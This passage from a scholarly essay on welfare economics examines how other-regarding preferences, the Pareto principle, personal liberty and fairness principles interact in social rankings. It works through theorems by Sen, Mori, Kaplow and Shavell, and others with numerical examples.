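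But no way of sharing the cost makes both of them better off. If the son pays for everything, he loses 2 and his mother loses 1. If she pays for everything, she loses 10 and gains 4 from sympathy with him, a net loss of 6. If they pay 5 each, he gains 3, while she loses 5 and gains 1.5, a net loss of 3.5. The survey counted her sympathy with his benefit but not with his costs.

The sum would have been correct if she cared about the project itself. Suppose it is a medical treatment, and she values his receiving it at 4 whoever pays. If he pays 7 and she pays 3, each of them gains 1. Economists call this concern paternalistic, because she cares about what he gets and not about how well off he is by his own standards. In 2007 Fredric Jacobsson and colleagues found some evidence of it: people would rather give others a health treatment than cash. So we need to know what the sympathy expressed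 in a survey is about before we dismiss it as double counting.

### Respecting the preferences people have

Fehr and Charness regard respect for people's preferences as the foundation of economics, so they conclude that it makes little sense to work out the best policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. Their evidence supports this, since only 5 to 20 per cent of people in the broad samples were selfish. They would also count people's concern for equal opportunity, which depends on how an income came about as well as on its size.

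Economists mostly choose social welfare functions themselves, and Manski fears that many are remote from what the population wants. He would let a person's utility include anything that person cares about, such as justice, future generations or other species. He acknowledges that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination, but he confines his analysis to people who want some form of equity, so he does not have to decide what a planner should do about the others.

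Two citizens who both want equity may also want different policies. Suppose a medicine cures 80 per cent of the patients in one group and 40 per cent in another group of the same size, and there is enough for half of all patients. Treating the same share of each group, one half, cures 40 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. Equalizing the cure rates requires treating a third of the first group and two-thirds of the second, which cures about 27 per cent of each. The planner therefore has to find out which inequality each citizen minds.

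Surveys of the public give little help on this question. In questionnaires that Erik Schokkaert reported in 1999, about 60 per cent of people thought it fair to give more to only one person, even if this increased inequality. In a 2001 study by James Konow, up to 80 per cent thought it unfair to increase two people's resources unequally, though the figure was much lower for some wordings of the question. Neither researcher told respondents how the recipients felt about each other.

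Robert Frank's argument for counting feelings about other people concerns status. Suppose Ann and Bob can each work overtime to pay for a bigger house. Each would lose leisure worth 3 and gain a house worth 2 apart from status. If only one has a bigger house, that person gains 2 from being ahead and the other loses 2 from being behind.

| | Ann's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither works overtime | 0 | 0 |
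| Only Ann does | 1 | −2 |
| Both do | −1 | −1 |

Ann is better off working overtime whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob, so both work overtime and end up worse off than if neither had. A tax on big houses could prevent this.

This is a good reason to find out about people's feelings, but a weaker reason to count them as welfare. When both work overtime, neither gets ahead, and each gives up leisure worth 3 for a bigger house worth 2. A planner who counted only houses and leisure would record the same loss as one who also counted feelings. But a planner who *assumed* that people cared only about houses and leisure would infer from the overtime that the bigger house was worth at least 3, and would see no loss. Whether feelings count as welfare matters when they are the only harm. If Ann inherits a bigger house and Bob minds, a planner who counts his feelings records a loss, and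 one who counts only houses and leisure does not.

Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment helps with some of these cases. If her son's hunger would make the mother miserable, her misery is part of how her life goes, and it would be strange to leave it out of her welfare. The citizen may want less inequality because she thinks it unjust, without being any happier when it falls. Her judgement is not a benefit to her, and counting it as one would give the same standing to the views of someone who thinks that poor people deserve to be poor. Citizens can express such judgements by voting and arguing. But the distinction gives us no reason to exclude the sadists' pleasure, because they really feel it. To leave it out, we need a moral reason such as Harsanyi's.

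### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen showed in 1970 that preferences about other people's private lives can make the Pareto principle conflict with personal liberty. In his example, either a prude, his lewd neighbour or nobody reads the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people then considered obscene.

1. The prude would rather that nobody read the book than read it himself. What he reads is his own business, so it is better that nobody reads it than that he does.
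2. The neighbour would rather read it than have nobody read it. By the same reasoning, it is better that the neighbour reads it than that nobody does.
3. The prude would rather read it himself than leave it to his neighbour, whom it might corrupt further. The neighbour also prefers the prude to read it, thinking it would do him good. By the Pareto principle, it is better that the prude reads it than that the neighbour does.

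Each option is therefore worse than one of the others. Sen proved more generally that if people may have any preferences at all, no rule for ranking social options can always satisfy the Pareto principle and also give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

The third step depends on what each man wants the other to read. If we count only what each wants to read himself, the Pareto principle no longer ranks the prude's reading above his neighbour's, and the neighbour gets the book. The paradox is therefore an argument for leaving out meddling preferences, or for dropping the Pareto principle when it relies on them. Some critics answer that the two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book. Sen replied that this would not protect liberty, because enforcing the contract would mean policing what people read at home.

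Personal liberty can also conflict with itself. Suppose Ann wants her front door to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to be different from hers. If both doors are white, Bob would rather paint his yellow. Ann would then rather paint hers yellow too, Bob would go back to white, and Ann would follow. If each has the final say over their own door, every combination is worse than another, even without the Pareto principle. Allan Gibbard published a problem of this kind in 1974. It arises because each person's wishes about their own door depend on the other's.

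### Measuring people by an equal allocation

Some economists have built social rankings that can include people's feelings about others without adding up utilities. In *Welfare Egalitarianism with Other-Regarding Preferences*, Treibich (2019) finds the perfectly equal allocation that each person would consider as good as the actual one, given everything they care about. Under this approach, society should give priority to the person for whom this equal amount is lowest.

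In his bequest example, two heirs must divide two houses, worth 1 and 0.49. Ann has Fehr–Schmidt preferences, and we can suppose Bob is selfish. Equal allocations carry no penalty for inequality, so Ann's equal amount is the same as her utility.

| | Ann's equal amount | Bob's equal amount | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the large house | 1 − 0.51β, which is above 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
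| Bob gets the large house | 0.49 − 0.51α, which is below 0.49 | 1 | Below 0.49 |
| They sell both and split the money | Half the proceeds | Half the proceeds | Half the proceeds |

If the heirs keep the houses, Ann should get the large one, because she minds being behind and Bob does not. Selling is better only if half the proceeds exceed 0.49, so the sale has to bring more than 0.98. The houses are worth 1.49 together, so the heirs should accept a loss of up to about a third of that for the sake of equality.

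The result changes if Ann is generous and adds half of Bob's share to her own. With the small house her utility is 0.49 + 0.5 = 0.99, which she finds as good as an equal 0.66 each. The lower of the two equal amounts is then 0.66 if she gets the small house and 0.49 if she gets the large one, because 0.49 is all Bob would have. So she should get the small house, although she would prefer the large one. If she were spiteful and subtracted half of Bob's share, she would get the large house again. Fleurbaey's worry about the contingent distribution of kindness and malice therefore applies to this rule. A defender can say that the generous Ann minds the small house less, but she still gets less because of a virtue.

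Decerf and Van der Linden (2016) separate two questions that Treibich answers together: whether feelings about other people should count in judging efficiency, and whether they should count in judging equality. They find that if equality means equality of resources, some social ordering functions respect efficiency as judged by people's full preferences, yet make no use of their feelings about others.

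In this model, a ranking that ignores feelings about other people need not overrule a unanimous preference, because people may resent what others have but never gain from it, and because the model excludes societies so envious that everyone would welcome having less. For example, Ann and Bob might both prefer one allocation to another. If one of them had a worse bundle in the preferred allocation and the other had a better one, the person with the worse bundle could not prefer it. If both had worse bundles, everyone would be welcoming a loss, which the model excludes. So both must have better bundles, and a planner who looks only at bundles agrees with them.

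This model does not cover the generous mother. She and her son both prefer the split after her gift, with 4 loaves for her and 14 for him, but a planner who wants equal resources prefers 9 each. Decerf and Van der Linden also show that the ranking must take feelings into account once the planner stops defining equality by resources.

### What follows from unanimity

Two recent theorems show how the choice between the Pareto principle and personal liberty affects society's ranking of outcomes. *The Ethical Mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio 2025) keeps the Pareto principle and applies it to everything people care about. Society's ranking must then closely reflect people's ethical views. In particular, people's aversion to income inequality among strangers tightly limits how averse to inequality society may be.

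If social welfare counts people's concern for strangers, that concern can far outweigh self-interest in a large population. Suppose there are a million people, and each values an extra dollar for any stranger a thousandth as much as a dollar for themselves. Ann's own interest in her next dollar adds 1 to the total, and everyone else's interest in it adds about 1,000. If people think a dollar matters twice as much when it goes to a poor stranger like Bob, his next dollar is worth about 2,001, against 1,001 for Ann's. The ratio is almost exactly the 2 to 1 of people's ethical views, and Ann's and Bob's own interests hardly affect it. The result would change if people cared less about each stranger as the number of strangers grew. If each person valued Ann's dollar only a millionth as much as their own, her own interest would make up half of the total.

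The same arithmetic applies to how Ann lives. If a million people each care slightly that she wears a seatbelt, their preferences can outweigh her dislike of it. Eden and Piacquadio offer this kind of result as a new rationale for paternalism, arguing that society has to be paternalistic when people are paternalistic about one another's choices. That is awkward for anyone who values the Pareto principle on the grounds that it seems to leave people free to judge their own interests.

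### What follows from deference

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, starts from liberty instead. He requires that whenever two options differ only in what happens to one person, society ranks them as that person does. This condition, called individual sovereignty, is much stronger than Sen's, which gives a person the final say over only one pair of options.

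Mori assumes that people and society follow expected utility theory when they choose between gambles, and that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. A 1965 theorem by Peter Fishburn then implies that Ann's utility is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on her own outcome and one that depends only on everybody else's. This rules out cases like the matching doors, but Ann may still feel strongly about other people, including about inequality among them.

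For two people, the proof of Mori's main result is almost the same as that of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Both compare a joint toss, in which Ann and Bob both win a prize or neither does, with an opposed toss, in which exactly one of them wins. In Harsanyi's proof, society is indifferent between the tosses because everyone in it is. In Mori's, society must rank the tosses as Ann does because Bob's chances are the same in both, and by the second assumption she is indifferent. The rest of the proof carries over, so social value is a sum of one part for Ann and one for Bob. When only Ann's outcome changes, society must rank gambles as she does, so her part is the self-regarding part of her own utility, multiplied by some positive weight.

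In one approach, social welfare is a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, and Ann's feelings about Bob can affect only the weight society gives him. Harsanyi, who required society to respect unanimous preferences, instead added up people's full utilities, including their feelings about others.

Mori admits that a reader could reason in the opposite direction, because someone who is sure that other people's feelings should affect more than the weights has a reason to reject full-strength individual sovereignty. The examples of the sadists and the seatbelt support sovereignty, while the example of the mother's gift supports unanimity.

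The second assumption is the weak point. Suppose the prize is $1 and Ann has the average Fehr–Schmidt parameters from the meta-analysis (α = 0.533 and β = 0.326). The joint toss is worth 0.5 to her, but the opposed toss is worth only about 0.07 because she ends up either ahead or behind. She cares about the correlation between the two payoffs, so the theorem does not cover her. It does not cover Charness and Rabin's model either, unless people give no special weight to the worst-off. Participants in one of the experiments on risk also avoided gambles that paid two people different amounts, so real people seem to violate the assumption.

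We cannot simply drop it either. If Ann is inequality-averse and Bob is selfish, Ann prefers the joint toss and Bob is indifferent. Each has the same chances in both tosses, so sovereignty would require society both to prefer the joint toss, as Ann does, and to be indifferent, as Bob is, which is impossible.

Sovereignty also does little to limit society's ranking when one person's outcome cannot change without changing someone else's. If three people must fill three houses, Ann can move only if somebody else does, and Mori shows that sovereignty then doesn't limit the ranking at all. If a house may stand empty, people can move one at a time and his result holds in full. Likewise, the theorem applies to the division of 12 loaves only if society also ranks allocations that leave some bread uneaten.

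### Letting other people's regard set the weights

Mori's theorem leaves the weights open. He proposes deriving them from how much people care about one another. This requires at least three people, each of whom cares at least a little about everyone else and respects the others' own tastes. Society's weight on a person is then the geometric mean of the weights that everybody gives that person. For three people, this means multiplying the three weights and taking the cube root.

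| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's view | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Cara's view | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Taking the arithmetic mean of people's comparisons would give contradictory results. For example, Ann might think Bob matters as much as Cara, while Bob thinks he matters eight times as much as Cara, and Cara thinks he matters an eighth as much as she does. The mean of 1, 8 and 1/8 is about 3, so Bob would matter about three times as much as Cara. But if we average how much Cara matters relative to Bob, the mean is also about 3, so Cara would matter about three times as much as Bob. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so they would matter equally.

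Mori proves that this is the only rule that meets three conditions. When a decision affects only some people, society must ignore everyone's feelings about the rest. If everyone has the same preferences, society's preferences must match them. And the result must not depend on who holds which preferences, so Bob's concern for himself counts no more than Ann's concern for him.

The rule can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose a policy takes 1.1 from Ann and gives Bob and Cara 1 each. Ann gains 0.9 by her own weights, because she cares about the other two as much as about herself. Bob and Cara each gain 0.025 by their own weights. But society's total falls by 0.1, so the rule rejects a policy that all three people want.

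Mori's rule also reflects people's prejudices, which he calls a serious concern. If 99 people in a society of 100 give Bob an eighth of the weight they give everyone else, and only Bob gives himself full weight, society gives him a weight of about 0.13. Someone with many friends or a large family may likewise count for more than someone without them. Other rules that add up people's full utilities have the same problem. Mori suggests that if his rule describes how legislatures weigh people's interests, the danger of prejudice is a reason to have courts and a constitution that answer less directly to public opinion. That is a sensible use of the theorem, but the rule still has little appeal as a standard of justice, because the people others disregard are the ones who most need protection.

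### Letting people correct one another

Laundering usually leaves one planner to decide which preferences are wrong. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, let everyone decide. People may refuse to weigh their own preferences against ones they consider harmful, wasteful or immoral, and may replace those with versions they consider correct. Segal and Zhou describe two ways of combining the results. Each person can first combine everyone's corrected preferences into an overall view, and society then combines these views. Or society can first settle on a corrected version of each person's preferences, then combine those.

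The order can matter. In the table, Ann and Bob judge how well off each of them would be under two policies, after making any corrections they think necessary.

| | Ann's view of Ann | Ann's view of Bob | Bob's view of Ann | Bob's view of Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose we add across people but take the lower figure when Ann and Bob disagree. If Ann and Bob each add first, both get 5 for X and 4 for Y, so X is better. If we settle each person's figure first, X gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, a total of 3, so Y is better. If we add at both stages, X scores 10 and Y 8 in either order. Segal and Zhou prove that if the two methods always agree, society must rank policies by a sum of functions of the corrected utilities.

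Such a sum could exclude the sadists' pleasure in the beating, since nearly everyone would correct it to zero. But a majority might also consider a harmless religious practice wrong, and correct the believers' wish to follow it in the same way.

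## What the models offer ethical theory

Segal and Zhou's theorem shows how a society can combine its members' corrections, but not which corrections are right. Most theorems in this field similarly show what follows from certain moral premises, and a philosopher still has to decide whether to accept the premises. Paul Samuelson thought in 1947 that working out such consequences was the economist's proper job, whether or not the economist shared the values. Even so, the results have given philosophers reasons to change their minds.

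### Taking a principle apart

Fleurbaey explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that social choice theorists found two conditions in welfarism, the view that only well-being levels matter. The first, Pareto indifference, requires society to be indifferent between two options whenever everybody in it is. The second, an independence condition, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on people's utility levels in those two options.

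Suppose a grant would raise either Ann's well-being by 3 or Bob's by 2, and a planner counts Bob's gains double if he is blind. She gives the grant to Ann if Bob can see and to Bob if he can't, although the possible gains are the same in both cases. This violates the independence requirement. But she respects Pareto indifference, because when neither Ann nor Bob gains or loses, doubling Bob's gain of zero makes no difference.

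Amartya Sen's objection to welfarism concerns the other condition, Pareto indifference. He compared a society that taxes a rich man to help a poor one with a society that lets the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure. If each man is as well off in one society as in the other, anyone who prefers the tax has to reject Pareto indifference. A philosopher who rejects welfarism only out of concern for disabled people, however, can still accept the Pareto principle.

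### Rawls's index of primary goods

John Rawls thought that a just society, once it has secured basic liberties, gives its worst-off members as many "primary goods" as possible. These are things that help with any plan of life, such as income and opportunities. To say who is worst off, we need an index that combines these goods, but Roemer and Trannoy (2013) write in *Equality of Opportunity* that Rawls never succeeded in constructing one.

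The impossibility results explain part of the difficulty. Suppose the index gives a person one point for each $1,000 of income and one for each occupation open to them. Everyone has $20,000 and 20 occupations, which is 40 points. A reform would give everyone $30,000 and 12 occupations, which is 42. Rawls's principle favours the reform, but if people care a lot about choosing their work, they may all oppose it. Any index that ignores differences in people's preferences can conflict with the Pareto principle in this way. Even the claim that someone with more of every good is better off leads to a contradiction when combined with the Pareto principle, as in the cycle of four allocations in Fleurbaey and Trannoy's theorem. Anyone who holds both Rawls's view of advantage and the Pareto principle therefore has to weaken one of them.

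Using each person's utility function as the index, which some economists told Rawls was the obvious choice, would bring back the comparisons of satisfaction he wanted to avoid. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, argues that we need not choose between measuring satisfaction and imposing one list of weights on everybody, because we can compare people by their own rankings of goods. Healthy-equivalent incomes, from the section on ranking allocations, do this for money and health. For money and work, we could ask what income, with a choice of 20 occupations, each person would find as good as their present situation.

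This method would have suited Rawls in one respect, because it leaves each person responsible for what they make of their resources. It also keeps part of the claim that more is better, since among people who have all 20 occupations open to them, the richer person always counts as better off. But someone has to choose the reference number, and choosing 12 instead of 20 could change who counts as worse off.

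### Insurance that taxes the disabled

Ronald Dworkin proposed a hypothetical insurance scheme to compensate people for handicaps and lack of talent, but he did not model it formally. Roemer did so in *Equality of Talent* (1985) and found that buyers who maximised their expected utility might insure against being healthy.

Roemer and Trannoy illustrate the problem with Andrea, who is healthy, and Bob, who has a handicap and needs $2 to get the welfare Andrea gets from $1. Andrea's utility is the square root of her wealth, and Bob's is the square root of half his wealth. They have $90 between them. Before birth, two souls each have an even chance of becoming Andrea or Bob, so each wants the division with the highest average utility.

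| Division | Andrea has | Bob has | Andrea's utility | Bob's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | $45 | $45 | 6.71 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
| What the souls choose | $60 | $30 | 7.75 | 3.87 | 5.81 |
| Equal utility | $30 | $60 | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

If Andrea and Bob start with $45 each, the insurance contract takes $15 from Bob and gives it to Andrea. At equal wealth, an extra dollar does more for Andrea, so each soul arranges to have more money if it becomes her. The souls behave like utilitarians, who in Sen's cake-division example also give the larger share to the person without a disability.

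The direction of the transfer depends on how cautious the souls are. If their utility were the logarithm of effective wealth, they would leave the equal division alone. If it were minus one divided by effective wealth, a more cautious preference, Bob would get about $53 and Andrea $37. Hypothetical insurance can therefore protect disabled people in this model, but only if buyers fear bad outcomes enough. How much they fear them is a matter of taste for risk and has nothing to do with justice.

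Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008), in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, extended the criticism to John Harsanyi's impartial observer. In their formal models, both Harsanyi's and Dworkin's devices recommend divisions of wealth that conflict with giving priority to the less able. Other writers attribute the conflict to the details of the device. According to *Taxation Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, it disappears in that paper's model of taxation if the veil hides more from the people behind it. The philosopher Michael Moehler also denies that the veil generally leads away from priority for the worse-off, according to Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016). Dworkin could add that he asked what insurance people would actually buy, and that few would pay to be poorer if they turned out to be disabled. This is a fair answer, but it requires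 evidence about real buyers, whose choices would reflect their attitude to risk as well as their view of handicaps.

Dworkin distinguished brute luck, which people cannot avoid, from option luck, the result of a gamble they could have declined, and he held people responsible for option luck. Fleurbaey (2007) raises a different objection to this view in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*. He imagines a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet once to feel the wind, crashes, and needs an operation he can't afford. The motorcyclist chose the risk, but he had no more control over the crash than other riders who did the same thing and got home safely. His tastes don't make him responsible for the crash either, because nobody wants to crash.

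Suppose a thousand people ride motorcycles without helmets, and one of them needs an operation that costs $100,000. Julian Le Grand's view implies that each rider should pay $100, the average cost of the choice they all made. Dworkin argues that if winners always had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who enjoy gambling would lose a way of life they value. Fleurbaey accepts that taking risks can be part of a good life, so a government may have to let some gamblers lose. But he thinks this is a reason to permit gambling, not to hold the losers responsible for their luck. The distinction matters for the injured motorcyclist because paying for his operation would not stop anyone from riding.

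### How ideas changed between the two fields

Economists who took up Rawls's principle usually turned it into a different one, the rule of maximising the lowest utility. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same income and opportunities, but Bob is miserable because he has set his heart on a career in opera and cannot sing. Society should move resources to Bob under the economists' rule but not under Rawls's principle, because Rawls thought people were responsible for their own plans. The misreading was still useful, since it led economists who study taxation to consider giving the worst-off absolute priority.

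Roemer and Trannoy think Rawls's own argument also mishandled responsibility. The people in his original position, who choose principles without knowing their place in society, do not know their plans of life. But Rawls wanted to hide only facts for which people are not responsible, and he held them responsible for their plans. He also hid how common each talent is, although this is a fact about the world, not an advantage that anyone has by luck. With so little information, the people choosing have a reason to protect the worst-off only if they are extremely cautious, and rationality does not require extreme caution. Roemer and Trannoy conclude that deriving priority for the worst-off requires a premise about solidarity as well as rationality and impartiality. Rawls had other reasons for his principle, such as whether people could keep to their agreement, so the criticism weakens one argument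 for the principle but does not refute it.

Dworkin and later philosophers, including Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, developed the view that inequality is unjust when it comes from circumstances and acceptable when it comes from choices. Elizabeth Anderson named this view luck egalitarianism. When economists turned it into statistics, they found that it was less definite than it looked. The table shows the incomes of four groups of equal size.

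| | Low effort | High effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor background | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Rich background | 20 | 20 | 20 |

One method compares the average incomes of people from different backgrounds. These averages are equal here, so by this method there is no inequality of opportunity. Another method measures how far incomes are from a distribution in which only effort makes a difference. If we give everyone the average for their level of effort, those who make little effort get 15 and those who work hard get 25, so every group is 5 away from its fair income. The results differ because, in the first method, a disadvantage at one level of effort can cancel an advantage at another. The conflict between compensation and reward, discussed in the section on unequal talents, has a similar source.

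Researchers seldom observe effort, so Roemer ranks people within their own group. Someone who does better than 80 per cent of people from poor backgrounds counts as having tried as hard as someone who does better than 80 per cent of people from rich ones. If people from poor backgrounds work less on average, the method attributes the difference to their background, which a critic could dispute. The method also leaves open how much more the person at the 80th percentile should get than the person at the 20th. In *On Several Approaches to Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2012) admits that nobody knows the right rewards for effort, and proposes a further theory to limit how much inequality is acceptable. Philosophers had argued for decades about which inequalities people are responsible for, but a luck egalitarian also needs to say how large those inequalities may be.

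### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used a formal result to challenge moral philosophy. They proved that if a method of ranking social states takes account of something besides individuals' utilities, such as whether a punishment fits the crime, and responds smoothly to small changes in the amount of some good, it must sometimes rank one state above another that everybody prefers.

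1. Suppose two systems of punishment would leave each of 100 citizens equally well off, but punishments fit the crimes only under the first.
2. Anyone who gives the principle independent weight must rank the first system higher. Suppose the difference is worth $50 in total.
3. Now give every citizen 40 cents under the second system. This adds $40, so the first system still ranks higher.
4. Every citizen is now better off under the second system, so the ranking violates the Pareto principle.

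If the principle had less weight, a smaller gift would produce the same result. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must reject every such view, including the views that rewards should follow merit, that tax policy should treat similar people alike for its own sake, and that people's capabilities, not their utilities, should guide social decisions.

In 2003 Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang replied that the theorem rules out less than this, because it applies only to the choices of one society with one set of utility functions. The planner who counts Bob's gains double if he is blind ranks options by utility alone within each society, and only the weights differ between a society where he is blind and one where he can see. Kaplow and Shavell accept the point but call it irrelevant, because the fairness principles people actually use, "from Aristotle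 to Kant to the moderns", also apply within one society. They are right about the principle that punishment should fit the crime. But they overlook principles about whose gains matter more, such as Fleurbaey and Maniquet's rule that low skill counts as a disadvantage. A society can follow that rule and still be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* puts the Pareto principle first and uses fairness only when people's preferences conflict. Each citizen has a right to the fair system but can waive it. If all 100 would rather have the 40 cents, the second system should be adopted, but if one of them would lose by it, the fairness principle decides. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a change of two pennies in one person's position could alter the basis of the decision. Chang replies that a reform that harms nobody differs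 in kind from one that sacrifices somebody, however small the harm. This seems correct for rights that protect someone, but it is less convincing for punishments, because the person who loses a penny under the second system may have no complaint about the fairness of anybody's sentence.

Chang's approach also has technical drawbacks. His rankings can jump when one person's position changes slightly, so they are not smooth in the way the theorem requires. Because he starts from the fairest available option, the ranking of two options can depend on what else is available.

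The theorem's force also depends on which preferences count as welfare. Kaplow and Shavell include people's tastes for fairness, so if even one of the 100 citizens would rather have fitting punishments than 40 cents, the second system is no longer unanimously preferred. Chang points out that a society containing one person who always sides with a fairness principle can follow that principle without ever violating the Pareto principle. If we instead counted only what happens in each person's own life, conflicts between fairness and the Pareto principle would be much more common, but the Pareto principle would be less compelling. All 100 citizens might gain 40 cents under the second system and still vote against it because they think it unjust. A planner who imposed it would raise everyone's welfare in this narrower sense while overruling all of them.

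Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, objects to treating fairness as a taste. A principle of fairness applies even to people who don't care for it, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who would prefer to go 120 miles an hour. He adds that preferences cannot settle whose preferences should count or how to combine them. Most economists leave animals out of their calculations, for example, which is a moral judgement. Kaplow and Shavell could agree, since they allow society to care about how well-being is distributed and deny only that anything besides well-being should matter. Hockett's argument does more to undermine the view that respecting preferences frees economists from making moral judgements.

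The theorem also does not support any particular measure of welfare. *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* separates the moral claim that well-being is what matters from the technical choice of a number to represent it. A government that maximised reported life satisfaction could choose a policy that everyone disliked, if people also cared about things the survey left out.

### What a ranking leaves out

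Some philosophical disputes are about the reasons for ranking outcomes, not the rankings themselves. Suppose Ann has 10 and Bob has 5, and Ann's share falls to 5 with no benefit to Bob. An egalitarian can agree that this is worse overall but think it better in one respect, because it is more equal. Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection is that the change is better in no respect. Fleurbaey thinks it hard to imagine how economists could build this objection into their models, since two people can rank every outcome the same way and still disagree about it.

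The models do capture a related disagreement between prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are badly off, and egalitarians, who care how people stand in relation to one another. Suppose Ann and Bob could have either 4 each or 3 and 6, and the choice doesn't affect a third person, Cara. A prioritarian who adds up square roots prefers 3 and 6 whatever Cara has. An egalitarian might instead take the total and subtract a third of the gaps between all pairs of people. If Cara has 10, this egalitarian also prefers 3 and 6 (14.3 against 14), partly because having 6 brings Bob closer to her. If Cara has 1, the egalitarian prefers 4 each (7 against 6.7). Economists often assume that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking, because this simplifies the formulas, but the assumption excludes this kind of egalitarian.

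Under Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, people are entitled to what they acquired through a just history, free of theft, fraud and slavery. Two societies can therefore have identical bundles even though one is just and the other unjust, but a model that ranks only allocations has to treat them as the same. If economists added the history to the description of each society, Kaplow and Shavell's argument would apply, and Nozick would have to accept that a just history may sometimes be worse for everyone.

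John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, unlike other reasons for giving that person something. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann would benefit slightly more from it than Bob. Broome can say that we should give it to Ann and that this is unfair to Bob, whose claim is nearly as strong. A social ranking would show only that giving it to Ann is better. Broome's theory also explains why a lottery seems fair in Diamond's kidney case, because each patient's claim gets at least a chance of being satisfied.

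Elizabeth Anderson's relational view of equality is also hard to model. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal income, health and schooling in each of two towns, but in one town officials ignore Bob and shopkeepers serve him last because he is disabled. Giving Bob more money or goods would not make the town treat him as an equal, and a planner who tried to compensate him this way would have misunderstood his complaint. This remains true even if an economist counts respect among the goods in Bob's bundle, and even if Bob minds the treatment and his preferences reflect it. Models of other-regarding preferences do not solve this problem, because they describe how people feel about one another's shares, not how they treat one another.

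### Whether popular judgements are evidence

Philosophers often test a principle against a case and expect readers to share their reaction, as T. M. Scanlon did with his example of a man trapped at a television station. Questionnaires can show whether people do. James Konow used such evidence in 2003 to assess the main theories of justice, and Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert defended the approach in their book *Empirical Social Choice* (2012).

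Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel published an early example in 1984. Jones and Smith must divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados. Jones gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 from either fruit. If Jones takes 8 grapefruits and Smith takes everything else, each gets 800 milligrams, and most respondents chose this division. Far fewer chose it when the numbers described how much the two men liked the fruit rather than how much it nourished them. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so the answers count against such rules and support the distinction between needs and tastes that Dworkin argued for.

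This evidence can help because philosophers already rely on intuitions, but usually their own and those of people like them. A larger and more varied sample can show that a judgement seems obvious only to members of one profession. A theory that almost nobody can accept, even after thinking about it, also has a practical weakness, because citizens are unlikely to support institutions based on it.

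The case against treating people's judgments as evidence about justice is that people can agree and be wrong. Majorities have accepted slavery, and respondents may favour principles that benefit people like themselves. Their answers also change with the wording of the question. In the spectator experiments, people in Norway and people in China disagreed about inequality that came from luck. If both sets of answers are evidence about justice, either justice itself varies between countries, or one group is mistaken and the experiments cannot show which group it is.

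Konow argued that people who seem to disagree about justice often apply similar principles to different beliefs about the facts, and he reported in 2009 that impartial spectators agreed more when they knew more about the case. Agreement among informed, impartial people is better evidence of what is just than a raw majority, because self-interest and ignorance are less likely to explain it. It is still not proof, since such people can share a prejudice.

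There is also a democratic reason to consult people that holds even if they are wrong. Manski wants economists to base social welfare functions on the values that members of a society actually hold, and a government may have good reason to respect its citizens' views on inequality even when a philosopher could refute them. A survey meant to learn about justice should give the most weight to informed people with nothing at stake, but a survey meant to find out what citizens want has to count everyone's answer equally, including the answers of people who will pay the tax.
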